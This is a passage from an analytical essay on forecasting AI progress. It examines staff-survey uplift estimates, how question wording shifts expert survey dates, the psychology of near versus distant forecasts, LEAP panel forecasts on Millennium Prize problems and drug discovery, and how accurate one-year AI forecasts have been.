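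The evidence for the starting uplift is poor. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. But this disagreement changes the forecast date fairly little. With a five-month doubling time, a starting uplift of 4 gives September 2027, and Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 gives spring 2030. That range of under three years is much narrower than one of 21 years, but it depends on the doubling time, and the main evidence for that also comes from staff surveys.

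The group also extrapolated revenue. Uplift, revenue and task length all gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

### What could limit the feedback

Another objection is that AI will speed up researchers but may not speed up progress very much. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power that AI can't quickly create. Ideas also get harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first.

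*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how large these losses could be. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, starts from a doubling in the overall pace of progress, which comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they have to improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better algorithms depend on researchers' labour and on experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithms speed up by only the square root of the speedup in labour, so labour has to go four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times to allow for ideas getting harder to find. Staff at Anthropic informally report about twelve times.

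This result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. The range of 4 to 9 would become about 3 to 5 if labour had twice the weight of experiments, and 8 to 27 if it had half the weight. Cotra's formula also allows extra labour to make up for scarce experiments without limit. If some experiments are indispensable, they will limit progress no matter how many AI researchers there are.

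On either account, the limits weaken the feedback without removing it. The AI Futures Model has included them since December 2025, and they account for part of that year's delay. They matter most after AI can do all the research, when they affect takeoff speed.

Some evidence suggests that the limits aren't binding yet. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), and no strong diminishing returns, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders can't fully check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

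Other limits could appear as AI takes over more of the work. Halstead suggests that AI's judgement and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, might improve more slowly than its technical skill. Companies would then still need people to check work that AI could otherwise do alone. He thinks today's uplift figures already reflect some of this checking, but extending them would still give too early a date if the need for it grew. METR's finding about bottlenecks extends only one year ahead, so it does little to rule this out for 2030 or 2040.

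## The case that distant answers depend on how the question is put

Few people have a settled opinion on whether machines will outdo humans at everything by 2060, so most have to work out an answer when surveyed, and the wording of the question may shape their answer. An apparent difference between someone's near and distant forecasts could then come from the questions rather than from any theory about AI. The arguments for extending trends and for building in breaks both assume that a forecast reports what the forecaster believes, which may not be true for distant dates.

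The main evidence for this view comes from split-sample experiments, in which a survey team randomly divides its respondents and asks each group about the same belief in a different way. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, how the question was asked is the most likely cause of any large gap between their answers.

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

ESPAI ran a large experiment of this kind by randomly assigning each respondent either fixed-years or fixed-probabilities questions and using that form for every question about timing. In October 2023 the team invited researchers who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. 1,714 researchers gave usable answers about HLMI, defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

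Grace and colleagues found that the average of the fitted gamma curves reached 50% after 34 years (2057, counting from 2023) with fixed-years questions and after 17 years (2040) with fixed-probabilities questions. They weighted both forms equally to get the survey's headline date of 2047, because they don't know which is more accurate.

A gap of this size matters for planning. Under a constant annual hazard, a 50% chance at 17 years implies a 33% chance within ten years, while a 50% chance at 34 years implies only 18%. The gap is also larger than the 13-year shift in the headline date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

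### The same experiment in other surveys

This effect had already appeared in ESPAI's first round, in 2016. That survey's 352 respondents put HLMI 45 years away, a forecast that is now out of date. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report that the form of the question changed the answers to every question about timing, and that they saw the same effect in pilot studies. Their regression on HLMI dates implies that the fixed-probabilities form shortened the predicted wait by about 29%, a result that was barely statistically significant. Where respondents had gone to university made a larger difference. Those with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74.

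In a 2019 survey, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues found a larger effect. They asked 289 researchers about a slightly easier milestone, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Their regression implies that fixed-probabilities questions made timelines 43% shorter, with an uncertainty range of about 17% to 61%. They report 57% shorter, but that misreads the coefficient, which is −0.570 on a logarithmic scale. Since e^(−0.570) is about 0.57, the wait was 57% as long. The result would not survive a correction for the number of variables they tested, and they ask anyone who cites it to say so.

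They also re-surveyed 2016 participants and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. The group's median date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, which was not a statistically significant change overall. The change was significant among people who had answered fixed-years questions both times (p = 0.03), but not among those who had answered fixed-probabilities questions (p = 0.86). The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the form of a question may affect whether a survey detects a change of mind.

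In a more recent experiment, run in May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public when AI systems would have experiences of their own, such as seeing or feeling pain (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Half gave the probability that this would happen by 2024, 2034 and 2100, and half gave the years by which it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. This time the two forms of the question produced about the same median date, but the results differed for earlier and later dates, as the AI researchers' median probabilities show.

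| Subjective experience in AI by | Fixed-years questions | Fixed-probabilities questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 22% | 8% |
| 2034 | 30% | 12% |
| 2050 | 49% | 50% |
| 2100 | 71% | 90% |

These figures come from curves that the researchers fitted to each person's answers. Converted into annual hazards, the fixed-years answers fall from about 3.6% a year before 2034 to 2.0% between 2034 and 2050, and then to 1.1%, while the fixed-probabilities answers rise from 1.2% to 3.6% and then stay above 3%. The exact rates mean little, because medians taken year by year don't describe any one person's view. Still, someone who saw only the fixed-probabilities answers might conclude that AI researchers expect a break in the 2030s, while someone who saw only the fixed-years answers might conclude the opposite.

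The experiment also weakens the idea that only distant answers depend on how the question is put. Answers to the two forms of the question agreed for 2050, 26 years away, but differed by a factor of two and a half for 2034, 10 years away.

### Why the form might matter

Nobody has established why different forms of the question get different answers. Zhang and colleagues leave this to future research, and none of these surveys was designed to separate the possible causes, although their data help to narrow them down.

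One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number a question mentions. Respondents asked about 10, 20 and 40 years may take these as sensible dates to consider and spread their probability across them. If so, offering nearer years should produce earlier forecasts. None of the surveys varied the years at random, but the 2019 survey came close to testing this by accident. For narrow milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, it used 1, 5 and 10 years instead of the 2016 survey's 10, 20 and 50.

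Forecasts for 13 of 18 milestones were earlier than in 2016, and the date for an AI-written bestseller moved almost 25 years earlier. This happened even though the new questions set a higher bar, asking when someone would publicly achieve each milestone and not merely when it would be feasible. The HLMI question still used distant years, and its median date barely moved, from 2058 to 2060. Milestone dates moved later among returning respondents who answered fixed-probabilities questions, which used the same probabilities as before. These results fit anchoring but are weak evidence for it, because AI's ability to write had improved a lot between the surveys and the higher bar could explain the returning respondents' later dates.

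A question about probabilities gives better evidence of anchoring. In an experiment cited by Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events.

Respondents may also avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who thinks an event has a 2% chance by 2030 and a 95% chance by 2100 might say 10% and 80%, because those answers feel safer. That would flatten the curve for fixed-years questions, as in the 2024 survey. But it can't fully explain ESPAI's result. ESPAI's average curve passed 50% after 17 years with fixed-probabilities questions, but was still below 50% at year 20 with fixed-years questions. A uniform pull towards the middle could lower an answer from 55% to 52%, but not to below 50%.

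Another possible cause is that fixed-probabilities questions make it hard to answer "never". Someone who sees a 30% chance that AI will never have experiences can't name a year by which the chance reaches 90%. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that this may have made the answers earlier, and their data support this. When they separately asked everyone for the chance that such systems will never exist, the AI researchers' average was 29%, so the average probability for any date should stay below 71%. With fixed-years questions, the average answer for 2100 was 61%. With fixed-probabilities questions, the fitted curves averaged 77% by 2100 and 90% by 2200. At least for distant dates, the fixed-probabilities form seems to reflect respondents' views less accurately. This explanation probably matters less in ESPAI, where some respondents typed "never" and the team recorded it as 100 million years.

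Part of the effect could come from the curve fitting. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 35% within 40. Someone who answers a fixed-probabilities question states the date with a 50% chance directly, but this respondent's date has to be read off the fitted curve. If the hazard after year 40 stays at its rate for years 20 to 40, about 1.3% a year, the date is year 60. If the hazard doubles after year 40, the date is year 50.

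The gamma curve also distorts people's answers. It has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's answers, and it always reaches 100% eventually. Other surveys have the same problem, including *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), which fitted gamma curves to forecasts of five AI scenarios. Dreksler and her co-authors used more flexible curves that matched each answer to within a year or a percentage point, and dropped the 9% of respondents whose answers no curve fitted. They may have found equal medians because of this method or because their subject was different. Refitting ESPAI's answers with the same flexible curves would help show which.

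### Every task or every job

ESPAI contains another wording experiment, which produced a much bigger gap. Some respondents were asked about HLMI and others about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but in all three rounds respondents predicted it would come much later.

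| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of full automation | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

The wording of the question seems to lengthen near and distant forecasts by a similar proportion. In 2023, full automation was 14 years away instead of 4 at the 10% point, and 93 instead of 24 at the 50% point, which is between three and a half and four times as long in both cases. The 2022 figures also have much the same ratio at both points. Distant answers look far more fragile when the gap is measured in years, 69 compared with 10, because the same proportional change adds more years to a longer forecast.

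Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they list several differences between the questions:

- The HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. The other question doesn't, so its later dates may allow for wars or other disasters.
- Before the question on full automation, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation that they think machines will take over among the last. Thinking about hard cases may push the final answer later.
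- People may read the questions differently despite the instructions. "Occupations" may bring to mind physical work, or the time it takes for employers to adopt machines.

The 2016 results suggest that asking about every occupation in the final question is only part of the problem, since the two kinds of question drew different answers even when people considered a single job. Grace and colleagues report that respondents with first degrees from North America put the automation of one job, AI researcher, 124 years away, but put machines that do every task, including AI research, only 74 years away. For those with first degrees from Asia, the figures were 109 and 30 years.

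The answers about tasks contain a smaller contradiction. In 2023, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. They gave HLMI, which includes that task, a 50% chance within 24 years. Different subsets of respondents answered the two questions, so individuals may each have been consistent, but the averages can't both be right.

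This gap is weaker evidence than the experiment with years and probabilities, because people can disagree about whether the two questions describe the same event. A respondent who thinks a job involves responsibility or trust that no list of tasks includes could sincerely give the later date. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions name the same event in the same words, so this explanation does not apply to them.

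### Always twenty years away

An older version of the sceptical view is the joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions, going back to the mid-twentieth century, for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They found that more than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction. If forecasters choose a comfortable number of years and add it to the current date, their predictions contain no information about AI.

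The data don't justify the word "always". Most of the predictions fell outside the 15-to-25-year range, and there were only 95 of them over six decades. By 2018 the research project AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of varying quality, according to Zhang and colleagues. Someone who expects AI in 200 years also has less reason to publish a prediction, so published predictions could cluster around 20 years even if opinions overall didn't.

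Surveys avoid some of this problem because the organisers choose whom to ask. ESPAI's forecast date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, stayed almost the same until 2022, and then moved up to 2047 in 2023. The distance between the survey and the forecast date therefore shrank from 45 years to 37 and then to 24. Had it stayed constant, the 2023 forecast would have been 2068. Individual forecasters have departed even further from a constant distance. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence, for example, was under five years away in January 2026.

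These shifts refute the claim that the distance never changes, but people may still favour certain distances. ESPAI's 2023 figure of 24 years lies inside Armstrong and Sotala's range. The 17 years from the fixed-probabilities half of the sample does too, but the 34 years from the fixed-years half lies well outside it, so whether the old pattern seems to hold depends on which half a reader looks at.

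Repeatedly predicting that human-level AI is the same number of years away isn't proof of bad reasoning either, since a constant annual hazard implies a constant median wait. A median of 20 years corresponds to a hazard of about 3.5% a year. At that rate, the chance of 60 years passing without human-level AI is one in eight. Forecasters who still held this view after 60 years would have some reason to lower their estimate of the hazard, but not an overwhelming one.

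### Which answer is wrong

If a change in wording changes people's answers, at least one set of answers fails to report what they believe. The change doesn't show which set is wrong, and the answers may still be informative. Grace and colleagues accept that large effects from minor wording changes count against the accuracy of their survey, even after averaging. They still think AI researchers' guesses are worth considering alongside other evidence, because the researchers know the field.

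The strongest support for these forecasts is that answers changed in the same direction under both forms, though the evidence for this is partly indirect. In 2022 the combined forecast for HLMI was 37 years, and the fixed-years forecast must have been longer, because fixed-years questions produced later dates in that survey too. In 2023 the fixed-years forecast was 34 years, so it had shortened. For the fixed-probabilities form, the clearest evidence is the statistically significant change in forecasts for full automation of labour between 2022 and 2023. If answers to both forms reflect the same news, the direction of change is more trustworthy than any of the dates.

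ESPAI's 2023 forecasts are hard to update using other surveys, because forecasts are only comparable when the form of the question stays the same. The panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in spring 2026 gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it comes before 2100. ESPAI's date for HLMI was 2047. The three-year difference doesn't mean that experts have grown more cautious since 2023, because the definitions, the people and the questions all differ. Within ESPAI, two forms of one question gave dates 17 years apart.

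Forecasts that come from a calculation depend less on how the question is put. METR's task-length trend gives a full curve, so reading off the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability gives consistent answers. But the inputs to a calculation often come from people's judgement. AI Futures Project, for example, relies partly on surveys of company staff to estimate how much AI speeds up research, and the wording of those surveys could affect the forecast date.

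## Whether forecasters reason differently as the date recedes

A forecaster who expects the same risk every year can still give very different probabilities for an event by 2027 and by 2040. Another might think about journal deadlines when answering for 2027 and about superhuman AI when answering for 2040, yet give probabilities that fit one smooth curve. Researchers therefore need forecasters' reasons as well as their probabilities to determine whether people reason differently about distant dates, and they have collected far fewer reasons than probabilities.

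### Experiments outside AI

People seem to trust theories more when predicting events further in the future. Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope (2006), in *Predicting the Near and Distant Future*, asked people how confident they were about the results of psychology experiments that would take place soon or much later. When a theory implied a particular result, people were more confident about the later experiments. The researchers suggest this is because people picture near events in detail, including what could go wrong, and distant events in outline.

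This could lead a forecaster to worry about chip shortages in 2027 but rely on a theory of self-improving AI for 2040. But "the trend will continue" is also a theory, and distance should increase confidence in it just as much. The finding is about how sure people are, so it can't be used to predict whether they will extend trends or expect breaks in their distant forecasts.

In studies of trends, people who continue a rising series by eye usually forecast a slower rise than the series shows, which psychologists call trend damping. In *Trend Damping* (2013), Harvey and Reimers tested the idea that people start from the last number and don't move far enough away from it. That can't be the whole explanation, because people forecast too steep a rise when the trend was shallow. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people expect the kind of growth they usually see.

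This mistake compounds, like any error in a growth rate. If a forecaster expects growth of 15% a year and the actual rate is 20%, the forecast will be 4% too low after one year and 35% too low after ten.

*Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) reports a different error. Participants forecast numbers from a random process in which unusually high numbers tend to fall back towards the average. They gave the latest number too much weight, and this error was also larger at longer horizons. Suppose the latest number is 8 above the average and half of any gap disappears at each step. The right forecast is 4 above the average for the next step and 0.25 above it for five steps ahead. Someone who thinks only a fifth of the gap disappears at each step will forecast 6.4 and 2.6, which are 1.6 times and about ten times the right figures.

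After a year of rapid AI progress, damping would make forecasts for 2040 too low, and overreaction would make them too high. Both errors may come from expecting most changes to last a moderate time, which would lead people to underestimate strong trends and overestimate temporary swings. Which error matters more for AI depends on whether recent progress is a trend or a temporary swing, and forecasters disagree about that.

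The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers LEAP's questions about AI in science, reports forecasts that look damped. One question asked what share of US electricity AI would use, starting from an estimate of 1% in 2024. The median expert expected 4% in 2027, 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040. This implies that the share would grow by about 59% a year until 2027, 21% a year from then until 2030 and 5.5% a year after that. If it kept growing at 21% a year after 2030, it would reach about 45% in 2040, more than the 40% that Murphy and colleagues attribute to all American homes.

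Experts with low forecasts mentioned permits, transmission lines, more efficient chips and the extra demand from electric cars. These are good reasons to expect slower growth, so a flattened forecast isn't by itself evidence of bias.

### Ten, twenty and sixty per cent

The Millennium Prize question is a better test because the panel gave probabilities for three dates and wrote down its reasons, and AI has since solved two of the problems. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts answered LEAP's second round of questions. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by the end of 2030 and a 60% chance by the end of 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

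The table shows these answers as annual hazards, counting from 1 September 2025. It also shows the experts' lower quartiles (3%, 10% and 30%) and upper quartiles (20%, 50% and 81%).

| Period | Lower quartile | Median expert | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2027 | 1.3% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| 2028 to 2030 | 2.5% | 3.9% | 16% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 2.5% | 6.9% | 9.7% |

The median expert's hazard is fairly steady. If the rate up to 2027 had continued, the answers for the later dates would have been 21% and 50% instead of 20% and 60%. The ten extra years explain most of the jump from 20% to 60%, and only a small part has to be explained by a belief that AI will become more likely to succeed in any given year.

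The near answers also match a simple base rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since 2000, or 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of another solution would be 9% by 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The match could be a coincidence, since the rate includes solutions by anyone, while the question covers only those involving AI. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whose answers were 2%, 40% and 80%, rejected the one-in-25-years figure. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that the problems are on average about 100 years old, so the true rate is much lower.

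The upper quartile's hazard instead rises after 2027 and then falls, much as Mayland's does. Each quartile may consist of different people at each date, so the columns don't describe any one person's view. But they do suggest that there are several kinds of forecast, which the steady median doesn't show.

Another group of forecasters also gave a fairly steady rate. Seventeen people on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted when an AI working independently would solve one of the problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) shows a 26.5% chance before 2030, a median of December 2035 and an upper quartile of August 2045. These figures imply a hazard of 6.5% a year from 2030 to the median and 7.2% a year from the median to the upper quartile. The group is very small and the question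 is stricter, but these forecasts also don't require a sudden change in the hazard at distant dates.

### The reasons behind the numbers

The written reasons look less uniform. Many experts with low forecasts pointed to the prize rules and the record of one solution in 25 years. Some said the rules made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet, no matter how good AI became. Others thought AI would need a new design to produce the original ideas needed for these problems, an objection that could apply to any of the dates.

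Experts with high forecasts often cited the January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis that Mayland had weighed. They also mentioned AI's gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and its progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard test problems. One sceptic replied by citing the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to contribute anything serious.

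The Forecasting Research Institute sorts these reasons by whether the forecast was high or low, not by date. Only the prize rules are clearly tied to particular dates. Mayland's interview is the best source on how one person's reasons changed with the horizon.

Mayland relied on the two-year rule for 2027 and added the chance of very powerful AI for 2040. Hassabis's remark influenced his forecasts most overall, and he was surprised that it hadn't pushed other people's answers for 2030 higher. His reasons shifted from a rule to a specific lead and then to a general theory about AI, which is roughly what Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope would predict.

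A careful forecaster's reasons would also change with the date, because a break has more time to arrive by 2040 and the waiting period matters less. Mayland's changing reasons therefore don't show that distance distorted his judgement. He is also only one forecaster, and he co-wrote the LEAP study and explained his answers afterwards.

Some of his thinking didn't depend on the date. He considered in advance two ways he might turn out to be wrong. He might have believed too much hype, or overestimated how hard the problems were for AI, because tasks that people find difficult are sometimes easy for machines. He thought the second mistake was more likely.

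Answers to other LEAP questions show that people disagree about breaks even when the date is near. Murphy and colleagues quote two experts on how advanced AI would be by 2030. One argued that the previous two and a half years gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five. The other called the last three years of progress immense and expected highly autonomous systems. Both were extending the same recent past, but they reached opposite conclusions. Others on the panel expected AI to speed up its own development by 2030.

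### What the deadlines measured

AI solved the first of these problems less than a year after the survey closed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem largely by themselves for 88 hours. OpenAI checked the result with Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

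Hassabis's remark had implied a solution by about mid-2026, so the forecasters who trusted it were nearly right about the timing, though another company found one first. Which company found it wouldn't matter for LEAP's question. The dispute over credit that followed wouldn't matter either, because the mathematicians with a competing claim to Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had also used AI.

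Whether the forecasts for 2027 count as wrong depends on how one reads the question. The question requires "credible reports" from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one with substantial help from AI. In the second case, a majority of five expert mathematicians must agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The question doesn't mention winning the prize.

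The prize has much stricter conditions. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires publication in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute. The institute convenes its own committee only after at least two more years have passed and mathematicians generally accept the solution. If experts think a published solution is probably correct, the institute can relax the outlet requirement but not the two-year wait.

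The Riemann proof doesn't clearly mark the start of that period. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), it arrived as 17 million lines of code with no explanatory paper.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has welcomed both results but has not declared either problem solved under its rules. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the prize process "deliberately unhurried". In December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance and said that reaching the human understanding the prize requires would be arduous.

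| Forecast date | If a statement from the institute is enough | If the solution must meet the prize rules |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Arguably yes already | No, because publication had to come by the end of 2025 |
| End of 2030 | Arguably yes already | Possible, if publication comes by the end of 2028 and acceptance is quick |
| End of 2040 | Arguably yes already | Much more time, with publication needed by the end of 2038 |

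Under the stricter reading, which Mayland used, the survey's 2027 deadline left less than four months for a proof to appear in print, so the answer mostly depended on whether someone already had a solution close to publication. His 2% could be an excellent forecast and still give almost no information about when AI would be able to solve such a problem. The 2030 deadline left a little over three years for AI to make progress and a journal to publish it. Even that could be too short for the institute, which took more than seven years to award its only prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture.

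Many experts probably didn't read the question this way. A 10% chance that a qualifying solution would appear within four months implies a hazard of about 32% a year, but the hazard then falls to about 4% a year from 2026 to 2028, and that drop is hard to explain. The looser reading makes the median answers much more consistent, although some experts may have answered 10% because 1% felt too extreme.

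The 2027 forecast was a poor measure of AI's mathematical ability. Under the looser reading, AI did something the median expert had given a one-in-ten chance, more than a year before the deadline. Under the stricter reading, low forecasts for 2027 will be correct because of the waiting period. The distant date is a better test of beliefs about AI because administrative delays take up so little of the time available.

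### Agreement about 2030, disagreement about 2040

LEAP's drug-discovery question also involves a slow process. The panel forecast what share of sales revenue from recently approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. The median expert answered 1.6% for 2027, 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2040. Superforecasters didn't differ significantly from experts for 2027 and 2030, but their median for 2040 was 45%, and the public's was 15%.

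For 2027, the public's figure, 2.5%, was higher than the experts', and Murphy and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. The two groups' figures for 2030 did not differ significantly, and for 2040 the experts' figure was well above the public's. The public therefore expected a sixfold rise between 2027 and 2040, while the experts expected a nearly sixteenfold one. This looks like stronger damping by the public, although its members may also have known less about how long drug approval takes.

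Known facts limit the answers for near dates. No AI-discovered drug had been approved when the panel answered, and successful drugs have taken an average of 10.5 years to get from the start of human trials to approval. Only drugs approved in the forecast year or the year before count as recent, so most of the drugs that could count in 2030 must already have been in trials. Because few new discoveries could be approved by then, people with very different views about AI could reasonably give similar answers.

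The forecasters gave more general reasons for the later date. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that several experts cited approval times to argue that 2027 was too soon. For 2040, many with high forecasts imagined that AI would have become a standard tool for finding drugs. Those with low forecasts pointed to slow-moving companies and thought the change could take a decade.

However, approval times limit the 2040 answer more than this picture suggests. At the historical average, a drug approved in 2039 or 2040 would have started human trials between about 2028 and 2030. AI tools invented in the 2030s could contribute only if trials became faster or if AI helped with drugs already under development. Some experts argued that AI would speed up trials. Those who didn't assume this should have pictured the laboratories of the 2020s instead of those of 2040.

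Disagreement within each group was also larger than the gap of 20 percentage points between the medians, so that gap overstates how much the groups differ. The middle half of superforecasters gave figures from 15% to 70% for 2040, and the middle half of experts gave 10% to 50%. A randomly chosen superforecaster would have a higher figure than a randomly chosen expert about 61% of the time.

### Dates for AGI

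The two groups don't always differ so much about distant dates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and its median superforecaster expected it in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The groups were almost as far apart on a much nearer milestone, eight-hour software tasks, which the experts expected in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2028.

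These dates also help to test whether powerful AI explains the 60% forecast for the Millennium problems. The median expert's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, after allowing for the chance that it doesn't arrive before 2100. If AGI made a solution certain, it would account for 20 of the 60 percentage points. The other 40 would have to come from the 80% of futures without AGI by then, which means AI would have an even chance of solving a problem in those futures.

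The calculation is rough because it combines medians from surveys eight months apart. But it suggests that most of the panel's confidence about 2040 came from expecting better mathematical AI, not from expecting AGI. LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding, since it covers every mainly non-physical occupation and limits the cost to five times that of human labour. An AI could solve a famous mathematical problem long before it met that standard. Mayland may have meant something less demanding by "super powerful AI".

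LEAP also asked one question about 2040 twice, which shows how much new evidence changes a distant forecast. The panel rated AI's expected impact on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over about nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

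The forecast changed less than one might expect if people overreact more at long horizons. This doesn't rule out overreaction, because nobody knows how far the news should have moved the forecast. A fairer test would ask one question about 2027 and another about 2040, repeat both at the same times, and compare the revisions with the eventual outcomes.

### An experiment that would separate numbers from reasons

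LEAP wasn't designed to show how forecasters' reasoning changes as the date gets further away. Each participant saw all three dates at once, which makes it easy to space the answers out sensibly. Experts' explanations averaged 92 words and often covered several dates, so readers can rarely tell which argument led to which number.

No published study seems to have randomly assigned people different dates for the same AI question and then classified the reasons for their forecasts. Researchers could ask one group about 2027, another about 2030 and a third about 2040. Readers who couldn't see the dates would then label each reason as a trend, a base rate, a rule or a structural break.

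To show bias, the researchers would also need to ask all three groups for the chance of a break in the same year, such as 2027, because more mentions of breaks for 2040 wouldn't be enough. If the group asked about 2040 gave a higher chance for 2027 than the other groups did, the horizon in the question would be the likely cause.

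## Which approach has been accurate over short and long spans

Many one-year AI forecasts have now reached their target dates, as have a few three-year forecasts and almost none of ten years or more. The record therefore consists mostly of one-year forecasts, where extending trends and expecting breaks lead to the most similar predictions because a trend has little time to break.

### One year ahead

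At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 participants' answers. The participants were unusually bullish, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | Value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
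| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI judged the forecasts of test scores mostly right, which is a little generous. The median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, whose result Epoch AI later revised upwards.

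The forecasters also had some luck with timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 72%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 275 of the 413 people in its ranking answered after this announcement. By then, a good part of the year's progress on those two tests had already happened.

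The hacking benchmark Cybench supports extrapolation. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that forecasters had left and found that many forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend, reasoning instead that the tasks were hard or that companies wouldn't want to publish high hacking scores.

Extending the trend worked poorly for revenue. Many people expected revenue to keep doubling or tripling each year, and their forecasts were far too low, partly because they started from an out-of-date figure. But even from the correct start of about $6.4 billion, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

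People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so the group's accuracy doesn't favor 2030, its median date, over later ones. AI Futures Project remarks that accurate forecasts of test scores would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for HLMI in 2030. But someone can expect rapid progress on tests and still expect HLMI to take decades if they think the tests leave out most of what human workers do.

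Forecasts of a dramatic break within the year did badly. *2025 in AI predictions*, which checks a number of public forecasts, rates as mostly false Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, although AI solved one in September 2026. McLau was right to take the possibility seriously, but missing by less than a year is still a failure for a one-year forecast.

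### LEAP's near misses

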